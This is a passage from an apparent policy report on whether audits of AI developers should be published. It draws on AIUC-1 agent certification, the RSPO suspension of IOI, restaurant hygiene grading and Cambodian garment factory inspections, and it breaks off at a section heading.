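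The AIUC-1 certificate also expires faster. It lasts 12 months and stays valid only if AIUC tests the product again at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. This schedule suits products that change often and is tighter than the one TRUSTe failed to keep. But each certificate typically covers particular products, not the whole company. The public sees a badge, which holders have also been able to display in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry since June 2026 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The test results are in a report that buyers have to request, and Fin, which holds the certificate, advises them to do so.

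In October 2026 the accountants' professional body, the AICPA, partnered with AIUC to combine a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and its quarterly retests (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). A buyer can therefore get evidence about the company's general controls and the agent's behaviour together.

Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance to certified companies. The vendor picks the auditor and decides which agent to certify. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave ratings that proved too generous.

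AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes harm. This is a better safeguard than TRUSTe had, provided that AIUC bears a good part of the losses. It works less well for harms that customers don't claim for, or for disasters too large for any insurer to cover. AIUC-1 includes controls against cyberattacks and chemical or biological misuse, but Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in its safety and society sections. Those sections are the closest to what the largest AI developers have promised governments.

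### The case for keeping findings private

Certifiers have good reasons not to publish everything. A SOC 2 report that describes a failed security control would help an attacker if the company had not yet fixed it. Companies may also show auditors less, or agree only to a narrower audit, if they expect the results to be published. Accountants restrict SOC 2 reports to readers who know enough about the system to interpret them, since an outsider might mistake a minor exception for a serious failure. They allow a shorter public version, called SOC 3, which leaves out the tests and their results.

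Audit findings can change a company's conduct even if they stay private. In AIUC-1's process, as Fin describes it, the company fixes gaps in its evidence and weaknesses found in testing before it receives a certificate. Business customers who read a full report can press for repairs, as the chemical manufacturers did when they shared inspection reports on their distributors. Publishing the faults would add little for those customers.

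These arguments are strongest for technical detail. They are weak for an audit's scope, the date of the last audit, and the number of problems that remain open, because publishing these would not help an attacker much. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that the 2026 recertification of Microsoft 365 Copilot recorded zero non-conformities, the auditors' term for departures from the standard. Companies could publish higher counts in the same way, but under present rules they have a strong incentive to publish the count only when it is zero.

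Certifiers want more disclosure than the public now gets, though mainly to customers and officials. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that customers may mistake the results of a narrow audit for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai, whose firm sells these audits, wants reports to state their scope, limits and material findings so that boards, regulators and customers can judge them. Customers will mostly look for risks to themselves, such as leaked data or an agent that issues the wrong refund. People who might be harmed if a model helped someone build a weapon are often not customers, so they have no account with which to request the report.

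## The palm oil company whose certificate was suspended

TRUSTe rarely revoked a certification, so its member list gave the public little information. By contrast, in April 2016 the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) suspended all the certificates of one of its founders, IOI, a large Malaysian palm oil company with a seat on its board. RSPO is a voluntary body whose members include plantation companies, manufacturers that buy palm oil, and environmental groups. It certifies plantations against environmental and social criteria, and refineries against separate rules for handling certified oil.

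### The complaint and the suspension

Aidenvironment, an environmental consultancy, complained to RSPO in April 2015 about three IOI subsidiaries in Ketapang, a district of Indonesian Borneo. RSPO's complaints panel took almost a year to decide. In a letter to IOI dated 14 March 2016, RSPO found that the company had cleared land at two of the subsidiaries without environmental permits, and more of it than a local decree allowed (RSPO 2016). At the third, IOI had cleared 141 hectares of peat, although it knew that RSPO's criteria and Indonesian law prohibited this. The panel rejected a charge that IOI had skipped RSPO's procedure for new plantings at two sites, because the planting dated from 2009 and the procedure took effect in 2010.

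The panel recommended suspending IOI until RSPO accepted an action plan from the company and reviewers checked its surveys of land worth conserving. According to RSPO's *Minutes of meeting of Board of Governors* (2016), the board agreed and asked for a public announcement. RSPO (2016) then told its members when the suspension began and which subsidiaries the complaint concerned.

The suspension covered the whole group, which mattered because the Ketapang plantations apparently had no certificates to lose. They were still preparing for their first certification audit two years later, according to Proforest's *Verification of IOI Group’s Implementation of Sustainability Commitments* (2018), a review IOI commissioned. IOI instead lost the use of certificates for its Malaysian plantations and refineries. When a suspension applies to the whole group, a company can't certify its best sites and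 keep its worst ones out of scope.

RSPO also tried to limit the disruption. Under its memo *Suspension of IOI Group's Certification* (2016), IOI could still sell existing stocks as certified. With a trader's licence, IOI could also buy certified oil from one competitor, have another refine it, and deliver it to its own customers.

### Why the buyers left

IOI at first estimated that it would lose only the premium on certified oil, less than 0.5 per cent of its revenue, The Edge Malaysia reported. That estimate left out customers who might stop buying from IOI altogether. By May the company thought about 7.5 per cent of its yearly earnings before interest and tax were at risk, according to a bank report that The Edge Malaysia (2016) cited.

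Unilever, one of the world's largest buyers of palm oil, announced on 31 March that it would stop buying from IOI over the next three months. Kellogg, Mars and Nestlé followed. Mongabay (2016) named seven more, including Hershey's, Colgate-Palmolive and Procter & Gamble. *IOI Case Study* (2017), by Forests & Finance, a coalition of campaign groups, put the total at 27 companies.

These companies had published policies promising customers responsibly produced palm oil. Unilever said the suspension had put IOI in breach of Unilever's policy (The Edge Financial Daily, 2016). Most of the other departing buyers gave a similar reason, according to Footprint's *Opening shots in a palm oil war*. Once RSPO announced the suspension, anyone could compare it with a buyer's policy and ask why the buyer was still trading with IOI. Buyers didn't need to judge for themselves what had happened to the peat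 in Ketapang, because RSPO had already done so.

Under RSPO's memo, buyers could in principle have kept getting certified oil through IOI. They left anyway, which suggests that they cared about their association with the company as well as the label on the oil. IOI was vulnerable to this because Europe and America accounted for about half of its revenue in 2015.

The suspension was only part of the pressure on IOI's buyers. Campaign groups spent much of 2016 urging companies to drop IOI, and the list of buyers in Mongabay's report came from a campaigner. Fewer buyers might have left in an industry with less campaigning. It is unclear how much the suspension cost shareholders. IOI's share price fell 17.6 per cent, from 5 ringgit to 4.12, between the March decision and May, but Malaysia's largest pension fund had been selling IOI shares since January. The price did rise 5 per cent on the day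 the lifting of the suspension was reported, according to The Sun's *RSPO suspension of IOI Group's certification lifted* (2016).

### A lawsuit, then new promises

In May IOI challenged the suspension in a Zurich court. IOI (2016) argued that breaches on plantations should not affect refineries, which RSPO certified under different rules, and that the suspension should not disturb existing sales contracts. It also called the penalty disproportionate because an RSPO-accredited auditor had verified its corrective work while the panel was still considering the case.

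Four weeks later IOI (2016) announced that it was dropping the case after talks with customers, campaign groups and RSPO. It promised to adopt RSPO Next, a stricter certification, from the end of the year. In ConfectioneryNews' *IOI drops legal action against RSPO* (2016), Eric Wakker of Aidenvironment said that the suspension had led to a more open dialogue, but that it was too early to say IOI had met the panel's requirements.

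IOI tried to live with the penalty, then to overturn it, before offering to fix more than the panel had asked. Leaving RSPO would not have helped, because the customers IOI wanted back bought from certified companies. This is the situation in the last row of Larkfield's table, where staying outside the scheme costs more than improving.

### Four months later

RSPO lifted the suspension from 8 August, announcing in its *Update on the status of IOI Group's certification* (2016) that IOI had met the conditions in the March letter. It promised that independent experts would visit the plantations and warned that it would suspend IOI again if they found significant failures. IOI got its certificates back before those experts had checked the work on the ground.

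Greenpeace's *Update for palm oil buyers and customers / former customers* (2016) reported that the panel had voted to lift the suspension by only a narrow majority. Greenpeace objected that IOI was still draining peat and had not restored the forest it had unlawfully cleared outside its boundaries. It accused RSPO of caring more about a founding member's sales than about its own standards. In September, RSPO (2016) described lifting the suspension as a response to "initial progress".

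RSPO has a reasonable defence. The March letter had asked for a plan and for reviews of some surveys, and the panel judged that IOI had supplied them. A certifier that adds conditions after a company has met the original ones gives the next company less reason to cooperate. If RSPO made a mistake, it was setting conditions that a company could meet largely on paper.

A week after the suspension was lifted, Chow (2016) reported in *Palm oil buyers hold off mending ties with Malaysia plantation giant* that Nestlé, Kellogg, Mars, Hershey's, Johnson & Johnson and Reckitt Benckiser had no immediate plans to return to IOI. Nestlé first wanted independent experts to verify improvements on the ground. So even after regaining its certification, IOI still had a strong reason to improve further.

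In December IOI and Aidenvironment agreed to close their dispute, and IOI abandoned 434 hectares on the Indonesian government's instruction, according to The Star's *IOI Corp, Aidenvironment close Ketapang complaint case* (2016). In April 2017 IOI promised to monitor its suppliers and to let outsiders verify its progress a year later. Greenpeace then suspended its campaign and advised buyers returning to IOI to require continued progress in their contracts.

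### What changed on the plantations

The best later evidence comes from Proforest, the consultancy IOI hired to do the verification. Proforest had previously advised IOI's refining business, so it called its work "external" rather than "independent". Its staff visited plantations in Malaysia but not in Ketapang, where the breaches had occurred. For Ketapang, they relied on documents, interviews and other organisations' reports.

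With those limits, the record in Ketapang is mixed. By 2018 IOI had completed or begun the recommended repairs to the 141 hectares of peat, including tree planting. IOI (2018) announced that RSPO's panel had closed the complaint that October, more than two years after returning the certificates. But in June 2018 IOI had acknowledged clearing land and building roads at another Ketapang concession before submitting its plans to RSPO. IOI also published its peat protection policy about a year and a half late. However, when managers at that other concession found peat and forest that earlier surveys had missed, they stopped work, and the damage covered less than one hectare.

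The largest gap was in IOI's oversight of its suppliers. Proforest's *Verification of the Implementation of Sustainability Commitments*, which covers the period to January 2019, found that IOI had no programme for checking its indirect suppliers, which made up most of the mills it bought from. IOI's progress on labour was clearer. Workers at the sites Proforest visited could get their passports back freely, whereas Forests & Finance had described problems with passport retention in 2016. Some workers still reported paying fees during recruitment.

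An older dispute over land in Sarawak, in Malaysian Borneo, lasted much longer. Communities there had complained to RSPO in 2010, but settling their claims was not a condition for lifting the suspension. EdgeProp reported a final settlement in June 2022, in which IOI's joint venture gave up 4,615 hectares. Campaigners had made resolving the dispute one of their conditions for a return to normal trade, so pressure from 2016 may have helped, but other causes could also have contributed over those six years.

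Nobody has compared IOI with a similar company that kept its certificates throughout. Still, the sequence of events is fairly good evidence that IOI made its new promises because buyers left. The evidence that the buyers' departure improved conditions on the land is weaker, and weakest for the forests around IOI's suppliers, which the certifier had not been checking.

### The Global Compact and the missed report

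The United Nations Global Compact is a much larger voluntary scheme with a simpler sanction. Companies that join promise to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and must publish an annual progress report. A company that misses one year gets the label "non-communicating" (Kimbro and Cao, 2011, *Does voluntary corporate citizenship pay?*). After a second missed year, the Compact publicly expels it.

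These penalties are for failing to report. A company that breaks the principles can keep its place by filing on time, while one with a better record can lose its place through bad administration. IOI's suspension, by contrast, followed findings about how it had treated land.

Even so, investors seem to react to the label. *The Penalization of Non-Communicating UN Global Compact's Companies by Investors*, by Amer in *Business & Society*, examined companies that had missed a report but that the Compact had not yet expelled. On average, their shares did 1.6 per cent worse than expected over the five trading days around the event.

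Amer used an event study, as Barnett and King did for chemical accidents. This method compares a share's movement with the movement expected from the wider market's. If the market rises 1 per cent and a share that usually keeps pace with it falls 0.6 per cent, the abnormal return is minus 1.6 per cent. Averaging over many companies whose events fall on different dates evens out much of the effect of unrelated news. IOI's 17.6 per cent fall is an unadjusted figure for one company over two months, so it can't be compared with Amer's result.

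An event study can show that investors changed their view of a company at about the time of an event, but not why. A company that fails to file a simple report may be short of money or badly run, and investors may be reacting to that rather than to a broken promise. The method also depends on knowing when investors learned the news, and it covers only companies with traded shares. Its main limitation is that it measures how investors penalize a company, not how the company responds. Amer suggests that investors may be able to press companies to comply, but a fall in the share price doesn't show that a company filed its next report, let alone that it treated its workers better.

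Investors also react to news about conduct. *Violating United Nations Global Compact Principles* (Borisova and Rockinger, 2016) studied news of companies violating the Compact's principles between 2009 and 2015 and found that share prices fell significantly on the day of the announcement.

### What a suspension notice needs

For outsiders to act on a suspension, the scheme should publish the rule behind it, including how far a suspension reaches, and the date it starts. RSPO could point to the exact criteria that IOI had broken, which made the decision hard to dismiss, but IOI went to court over whether a breach on a plantation should affect a refinery. Customers need the start date to know which products the certificate still covers. RSPO used it to separate oil that IOI could still sell as certified from oil that it could not.

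Customers also need to know the reason for a suspension, or they can't tell a late form from illegal clearing. The scheme should publish the conditions for restoring a certificate in advance, and at least one should require a change in conduct. A useful notice for Larkfield, the invented AI developer, might be this short: "On 3 March we suspended Larkfield's certificate for all its models, because it launched two of them before its safety team had signed the release forms. We will restore it after an auditor has checked the signatures and test records for the next three launches."

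The notice then has to stay where people can find it. RSPO has a public case tracker, and RSPO's *Minutes of the Complaints Panel meeting No.62025* (2025) record a company's monthly progress report being added to it. Many certificate directories, such as the one Schellman runs for its clients, list only valid certificates. A search there would presumably return nothing for either a developer that lost its certificate last week or one that never applied. A register that keeps former members, with the date and reason for each departure, would let a buyer tell the two apart. It would also make it harder for a company to resign quietly just before a suspension.

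## Restaurant hygiene ratings that the public can read

Hygiene ratings cover every restaurant, good or bad, whereas RSPO's suspension notice concerned one company that had failed badly. Customers can see the ratings at the door just before they decide where to eat. Fung and colleagues counted them among the few clear successes of disclosure. The inspections are compulsory, unlike an audit under a voluntary scheme, but in some places the owner may choose whether to display the result. Those places are a good test of whether the public assumes the worst about a business that doesn't display its rating.

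### Letter grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants post the result of their latest hygiene inspection in the window, starting on 16 January 1998. The inspector starts at 100 points and deducts a fixed number for each fault, such as 5 for food at the wrong temperature, 3 for evidence of cockroaches and 2 for a dirty toilet. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Below 70, the card in the window shows the score instead of a letter.

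Officials had inspected these restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results, which makes this close to an ideal test of publication. Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to make display compulsory. Until a city did so, its restaurants received the same cards but did not have to display them.

Jin and Leslie reported three effects in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), the first of which was on inspection scores. The average score rose from about 75 to about 90 between 1996 and the end of 1998, but they attributed about 10 of those 15 points to two changes the county made to its scoring rules during that time. They attributed 4.4 points to the cards where display was compulsory, and 3.3 where it was optional.

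They then used sales tax records to see whether customers cared. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at A restaurants, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average one, and by 0.7 per cent at B restaurants. It fell by 1 per cent at C restaurants.

They also estimated that the cards cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by about 20 per cent. This finding made the study famous. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials and commentators had cited the study in 61 per cent of the debates they examined over whether to adopt restaurant grading.

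### Did fewer people get food poisoning?

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California between 1995 and 1999, using other digestive illnesses as a second comparison. The method works only if food poisoning would have followed the same trend in both places without the cards. Ho and colleagues found that it would not have. They collected hospital data from 1983 onward and reports of salmonella, the most common cause of food poisoning admissions, from 1964 onward. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit southern California just before Jin and Leslie's data began. Its main source appeared to be a single large egg ranch. As the outbreak faded, admissions fell faster in Los Angeles than in the north, which had largely escaped it.

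Neighbouring Orange County did not grade restaurants, but its salmonella rate fell by 41 per cent in 1998, compared with 20 per cent in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, applying Jin and Leslie's method to the other southern counties as if they had introduced cards in 1998, and found the same "effect". They also used those counties as the comparison for Los Angeles, and corrected an assumption that hospital admissions for food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend in the comparison area. With both changes, the estimated effect of the cards was about zero.

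In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their finding of a fall relative to central and northern California but agreed that it was insignificant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the decline had begun in 1994, four years before the cards. It was also equally large across a region of 55,000 square miles in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors had had time to issue most of the cards. The outbreak seems to explain the decline much better than the cards do.

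The cards may still have improved or harmed health, because the corrected estimate for the original period has a margin of error of roughly 20 per cent in either direction. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) describes a study that compared the city with the rest of its state and attributed a reduction in salmonella to the city's letter grades. Like the Los Angeles study, it relies on the assumption that infections in the two areas would otherwise have moved together.

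Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, and said they had no evidence against them. The revenue result, which shows customers reading and acting on published inspections, therefore stands. The scores are now harder to interpret, because Jin and Leslie had relied on the fall in illness to show that kitchens had become cleaner and that inspectors had not just become more lenient.

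Their remaining evidence is that inspectors recorded 19 per cent fewer faults in the building itself, such as poor ventilation or damaged walls. An inspector can't easily overlook those, because the next inspector would see them. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of San Francisco restaurants, found that intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent relative to others after the review site Yelp began to show hygiene scores. An alert on the pages of the worst restaurants cut those intentions by a further 9 per cent, and a restaurant that had received an alert was less likely to get another.

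### Too many scores of exactly 90

Before the grade cards, inspection scores in Los Angeles formed a smooth curve. Afterwards there was a large spike at 90, the lowest score that earns an A, and a smaller one at 80. Some restaurants may have done just enough to reach 90. Jin and Leslie thought it more likely that inspectors were ignoring a small fault when a restaurant would otherwise have scored 88 or 89.

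Ho found in *Fudging the nudge* that restaurant grades in San Diego had become inflated. The Transparency Policy Project, which summarises this research, adds that inspectors' scores in New York were significantly inconsistent, so two equally clean restaurants could get different letter grades.

Publication can therefore make an inspection less accurate by raising the stakes for the person being inspected. Restaurants in Los Angeles did not choose their inspectors, and the county sent other officials to make random follow-up visits as a check on manipulated scores, yet the spike still appeared. An auditor whom an AI developer has chosen and paid would face a stronger temptation. Larkfield's scheme, for example, allowed one late signature. If the auditor found a second form signed an hour after launch, recording it would cost the client its certificate. Publishing the finding as well as the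 certificate would reduce the problem a little, because readers could see how close to the limit the company had come. (How coarse a public grade should be is a separate question.)

### The 0 to 5 rating in Britain

The Food Standards Agency launched the Food Hygiene Rating Scheme in 2010 and runs it with local authorities in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Local officials inspect each business and rate how it handles food, the condition of its premises, and how it manages food safety. They then give it an overall rating from 0 ("urgent improvement necessary") to 5 ("very good"). Anyone can look up a rating on the Agency's website, and the business receives a sticker for its door or window.

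Wales made the display of hygiene ratings compulsory in November 2013 and Northern Ireland did so in October 2016, according to The Caterer, a trade magazine. Display is still voluntary in England. In 2018 the Food Standards Agency said that a compulsory scheme was at least two years away (Coyne, 2018, *Delay in mandatory hygiene rating display*). In 2026 the Agency listed compulsory display among the reforms it was exploring. Its board will review the wider package in March 2027, and a public consultation will follow (Grylls, 2026, *FSA pushes for Big Food data in massive food safety overhaul*).

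Each year the Agency sends undercover auditors to see who displays a sticker. In late 2025 they found one at 95 per cent of businesses in Wales, 92 per cent in Northern Ireland and 70 per cent in England. In Wales and Northern Ireland display varied little with the rating. In England it varied a great deal:

| Rating in England | Share displaying a sticker |
|---|---|
| 5 | 81% |
| 4 | 51% |
| 3 | 29% |
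| 0 to 2 | 1 business of 20 |

Because 20 businesses is a small group, the Agency also sent auditors to 413 English businesses with ratings of 0 to 2. Of these, 71 displayed a sticker, but only one sticker was correct. Most of the others showed a 4 or a 5, and most appeared to date from an earlier inspection. Incorrect stickers were rare overall, since 95 per cent of the stickers in the main English sample matched the Agency's records. But a voluntary scheme still has to stop members from displaying old results as well as encourage them to display new ones. A certificate that shows when it expires, or links to a live register, would help.

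Compulsory display clearly makes poor ratings visible to customers. In Wales, 16 of the 19 businesses rated 0 to 2 displayed theirs. It is less certain that compulsory display also makes kitchens cleaner. Guy Poppy, as the Agency's chief scientific adviser, wrote a report on the scheme's impact on food safety, especially where display is mandatory. The trade newsletter Cleanzine gave the report's conclusion in a headline, *Food Hygiene Ratings display drives up food safety compliance, confirms report*. But the Agency runs the scheme Poppy was assessing, and hygiene in Wales and Northern Ireland might have improved without compulsory display.

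The Agency's 2025 survey gives no sign of a large difference. Among businesses with a rating of 4 or less, 82 per cent in England said they were making changes to improve it, compared with 83 per cent in Wales and 80 per cent in Northern Ireland. Of the businesses surveyed, 71 per cent in Wales had a 5, compared with 77 per cent in England. These comparisons are crude, because the three countries may differ in their kinds of business and in how strict their inspectors are. All English ratings are also online, so English businesses with poor ratings already have some reason to improve. In a survey reported in CLH News' *FSA Survey Reveals Public’s Growing Appetite For Healthier And More Sustainable Food*, 55 per cent of respondents had checked a business's rating, and 52 per cent would accept only a 4 or above.

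### Why silence should give a restaurant away

According to the unravelling argument in economics, compulsory display should be unnecessary. Jin and Leslie trace it to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. The argument assumes that businesses can prove their quality at no cost.

Suppose a town has 600 restaurants, 100 with each rating from 0 to 5. Customers know how common each rating is, and a restaurant's trade depends on the rating customers think it has. Stickers are free and always accurate.

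If no restaurant displays its rating sticker, customers treat every restaurant as average, which is 2.5. Restaurants rated 3, 4 or 5 are better than that, so they put up their stickers. Customers can then work out that a bare window means a 0, 1 or 2, an average of 1, so the 2s display theirs too. A bare window now means a 0 or a 1, an average of 0.5, so the 1s do the same. Only the 0s are left, and they gain nothing by hiding their rating because customers can infer it.

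Now suppose that half of the customers infer nothing from a missing sticker and go on assuming a rating of 2.5. Restaurants rated 3, 4 or 5 still display their stickers. A restaurant without one now looks like a 2.5 to half of its customers and a 1 to the other half, or 1.75 on average, so restaurants rated 2 also gain by displaying. Once they do, the customers who draw the right conclusion lower their estimate to 0.5, and the average falls to 1.5. A restaurant rated 1 would look worse with a sticker, so it doesn't display one, and neither does a restaurant rated 0.

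| Customers who read nothing into a bare window | Average assumed rating while the 0s, 1s and 2s are hiding | Average assumed rating while only the 0s and 1s are hiding | Who stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0s |
| 20% | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0s |
| 50% | 1.75 | 1.5 | 0s and 1s |
| 80% | 2.2 | Not reached | 0s, 1s and 2s |

A few inattentive customers don't matter much in this town. A restaurant rated 1 hides its rating only if at least a quarter of customers draw no conclusion from a missing rating, and one rated 2 hides its rating only if at least two-thirds do.

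England is further from full disclosure than any row of the table, because most businesses rated 3 and about half of those rated 4 don't display their rating. One reason is that ratings in England are not equally common. More than three-quarters of English businesses in the survey had a 5, so a customer who assumes that a restaurant with no sticker is typical will expect a rating close to 5. Even a business with a 4 can then gain by hiding its rating. Business owners seem to agree. When asked for the lowest rating they would consider good enough to display, 47 per cent of those in England said 5 and 42 per cent said 4.

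### How customers read a missing sticker

In England, a missing sticker is weak evidence of a dirty kitchen, and customers who avoid restaurants without one will mostly be avoiding clean ones. About 19 per cent of businesses rated 5 don't display their sticker, and because so many businesses have a 5, they make up roughly half of all those without a sticker. Businesses rated 0, 1 or 2 make up about 3 per cent of all English businesses and perhaps 8 per cent of those without a sticker.

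Many owners have innocent reasons for not displaying their rating. In the Agency's survey, 26 per cent of English businesses that did not display said they had nowhere suitable to put the sticker where people could see it from outside, and 18 per cent said they had never received one. Some of these may be excuses, since 86 per cent of English businesses claimed to display a sticker but auditors found one at only 70 per cent. As long as some owners have real reasons, though, others can give the same reasons falsely.

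Something similar happened in Los Angeles County. In cities where display was optional, revenue did not differ significantly between A, B and C restaurants. Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage had led people to think display was compulsory everywhere, so customers took a missing card to mean the inspector had not yet come. Scores in those cities still rose almost as much as elsewhere, but Jin and Leslie warn against treating this as evidence of unravelling, because owners may have been preparing for their own city to make display compulsory.

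*Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, studied Maricopa County in Arizona, which introduced voluntary grades in 2011. Only 58 per cent of later inspections led to a grade being posted online. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post them, but among those with an A, the best were less likely to post than the weakest, which makes a missing grade even harder to interpret. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants were "countersignalling", or staying silent because they had nothing to prove.

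A laboratory experiment can rule out innocent reasons for not displaying a rating, such as a sticker lost in the post. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) paired up players and gave one of each pair a secret number. That player could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and earned more when the other player guessed high. The other player earned more for guessing accurately. Revealing the number was free, so theory predicts that nearly everyone would do it. Instead, players revealed high numbers and hid low ones. Their partners were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses, and guessed too high. The players who hid low numbers had largely predicted this, and they earned more than they would have by revealing them.

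The experiment matters for voluntary audits because readers of audit results usually lack feedback. Someone who eats at a restaurant that displays no rating might discover poor hygiene by getting ill the next day, but a customer who buys from a developer that publishes no audit may never learn what the audit would have found.

### How far restaurants resemble AI developers

Inspectors can visit a restaurant without an invitation. In Los Angeles most inspections were random, the average restaurant had about two a year, and all inspections used the same list of faults. No owner could ask the inspector to look only at the dining room, whereas an AI developer can negotiate the scope of a voluntary audit. Unravelling also needs a common scale. Jin and Leslie point out that Los Angeles restaurants could have displayed their own scores before 1998, but few if any did until the county gave them a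 standard card.

Diners also choose where to eat again and again, often with another restaurant a few doors away, while a business that has built its software on one company's model may need months to switch. Repeat custom gives a company a reason to protect its reputation. In *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie (2009) found that a restaurant's incentive to stay clean was affected by how much it depended on repeat customers. Grade cards still improved hygiene, and they concluded that reputation may be a poor substitute for full information. This supports publishing AI audit findings even when a developer already has a good reputation to protect.

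Restaurant hazards are also simpler than those of AI models. A diner understands what cockroaches in a kitchen mean and is the person who would get ill. No comparable list of fixed score deductions exists for a model that might help someone attack a computer network, and the victims may never have used the model.

Restaurants are much easier to study than AI developers. Los Angeles County had more than 20,000 restaurants, each with its own score, and researchers still disagree about whether grading made anyone healthier. Ho and colleagues had planned to use hospital admissions as a main outcome of a randomised trial of restaurant grading in the Seattle area, but admissions varied so much by chance that the trial would have struggled to detect even a 20 per cent fall. There are only a few large AI developers, and the worst harms they promise to prevent would be far rarer than food poisoning,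 so researchers are unlikely to be able to measure how many disasters published AI audits prevent.

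## Cambodian garment factories, where publication stopped and resumed

Better Factories Cambodia, a programme of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, has inspected Cambodia's exporting garment factories since 2001. It published results for each factory until 2006, stopped, and started again in 2014. Because inspections continued throughout, these two changes come close to isolating the effect of publication.

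### Who inspects, and why factories take part

In 1999 the United States, which limited clothing imports by quota, signed a trade agreement with Cambodia that offered to raise the country's quota by up to 14 per cent a year if working conditions in its factories improved. According to Robertson (2020), in *Pioneering a New Approach to Improving Working Conditions in Developing Countries*, the ILO wanted to train Cambodia's labour inspectors to judge this, while the Americans wanted the ILO to do it because everyone would trust its reports. They agreed that the ILO would monitor the factories temporarily while training the inspectors.

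At first, factories could choose whether to take part. But a bigger quota would also benefit factories that had done nothing to earn it, so in March 2001 the government made registration with the programme a condition of an export licence. A factory can now stay out only by giving up exports, which makes the programme much closer to compulsory restaurant inspection than to Responsible Care, although the programme cannot punish anyone.

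Cambodian monitors arrive unannounced in teams of at least two, and the same team rarely inspects a factory twice. They work through several hundred questions drawn from Cambodian law and international standards, covering topics such as pay, overtime, fire safety, unions and child labour.

### What the public could see in each period

From 2001 to 2006 the programme published periodic reports on the whole industry. Results from a factory's first inspection appeared only in the totals. After a second inspection, the report named the factory and showed which recommendations it had carried out. Stanford Law School and Worker Rights Consortium's *Monitoring in the Dark* (2013) reproduces an entry from February 2004 on a recommendation to limit overtime to two hours a day. The entry names one factory that had complied and five that had not, but doesn't show how bad the overtime had been at any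 of the six.

In November 2006 the programme stopped naming factories, under pressure from the factories. The public reports then gave only totals for the industry. Managers still received the full report on their own factory, and buyers could pay for a copy.

In March 2014 the programme opened an online database with three parts. The first covers every exporting factory that has had at least two assessments, and shows whether it complies on 21 "critical issues", such as unlocked fire exits, correct minimum wages and no child labour. The second names factories that score more than two standard deviations below the average on a longer list of 52 legal requirements, which includes the 21. In a bell-shaped distribution, about one factory in 40 would score that low. The third names unions that led strikes and shows whether they followed the legal procedure. The Cambodia Daily reported that the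 first release covered 61 factories and put ten in the lowest category. For most factories, the answers to all the other questions stayed private.

### After the naming stopped

Ang, Brown and colleagues, in *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance* (2012), analysed 1,154 inspections between 2001 and 2008. On average, factories met 83 per cent of requirements while the programme was naming them and 89 per cent afterwards. The higher average afterwards doesn't show that naming was useless, because factories rarely undid improvements and those that joined later started from a higher level. The speed of improvement is more informative. While the programme named factories, average compliance rose from 82.5 per cent at first inspections to 84.8 per cent at second ones. Afterwards it rose only from 88.3 to 88.4 per cent.

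Ang and colleagues also estimated that naming raised a factory's chance of meeting a requirement for the first time by 25 percentage points in their main analysis, and by 45 when they compared each factory only with itself. Those figures are hard to interpret because a requirement that a factory already met at its first inspection counted as newly met, and first inspections supply about two-thirds of the data from the naming years but only 7 per cent from later years.

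Ang and colleagues' estimates for second inspections avoid that problem. In the full data, naming raised the chance by about 37 percentage points, but some factories had gone four years between recorded inspections, which gave them longer to improve. When the researchers used only inspections from June 2006 to May 2007, the increase was about 20 percentage points. Naming made little or no difference at third inspections.

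Ang and colleagues also looked at whether a factory's main buyer had a reputation to protect, judging this by whether the buyer published material on its social responsibility. Factories with such a buyer were about 4 percentage points more likely to meet any given requirement, though this may be partly because good factories attract careful buyers. After the naming stopped, these factories kept improving, but more slowly. The other factories got worse, though they did not fall back to where they had started. Ang and colleagues conclude that naming had restrained factories that could otherwise benefit from the good reputation of Cambodian clothing without contributing to it.

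Public naming ended for every factory at the same time, so the study has no factories that were still named to compare them with. Other things also changed around then. The American quota ended in January 2005, and with it the reward for good conditions. The programme introduced a new survey that December, and from then on monitors made a full check at every visit instead of following up earlier problems. The narrow window starts in June 2006, after both changes, so neither can easily explain the result there.

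A bigger difficulty is that the Cambodia Daily and the programme's own case study, Better Work's *Transparency in Cambodia's Garment Sector Working Conditions*, both say naming ended in 2005. If they are right, the inspections from mid-2006 that Ang and colleagues counted as public were not public, and the slowdown must have had another cause. However, the case study is not a careful source. It says naming cut the probability of non-compliance by 4.7 per cent, but the estimate of that size in Ang and colleagues' paper shows that compliance was 4.7 percentage points lower in the naming years.

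### Published and unpublished requirements after 2014

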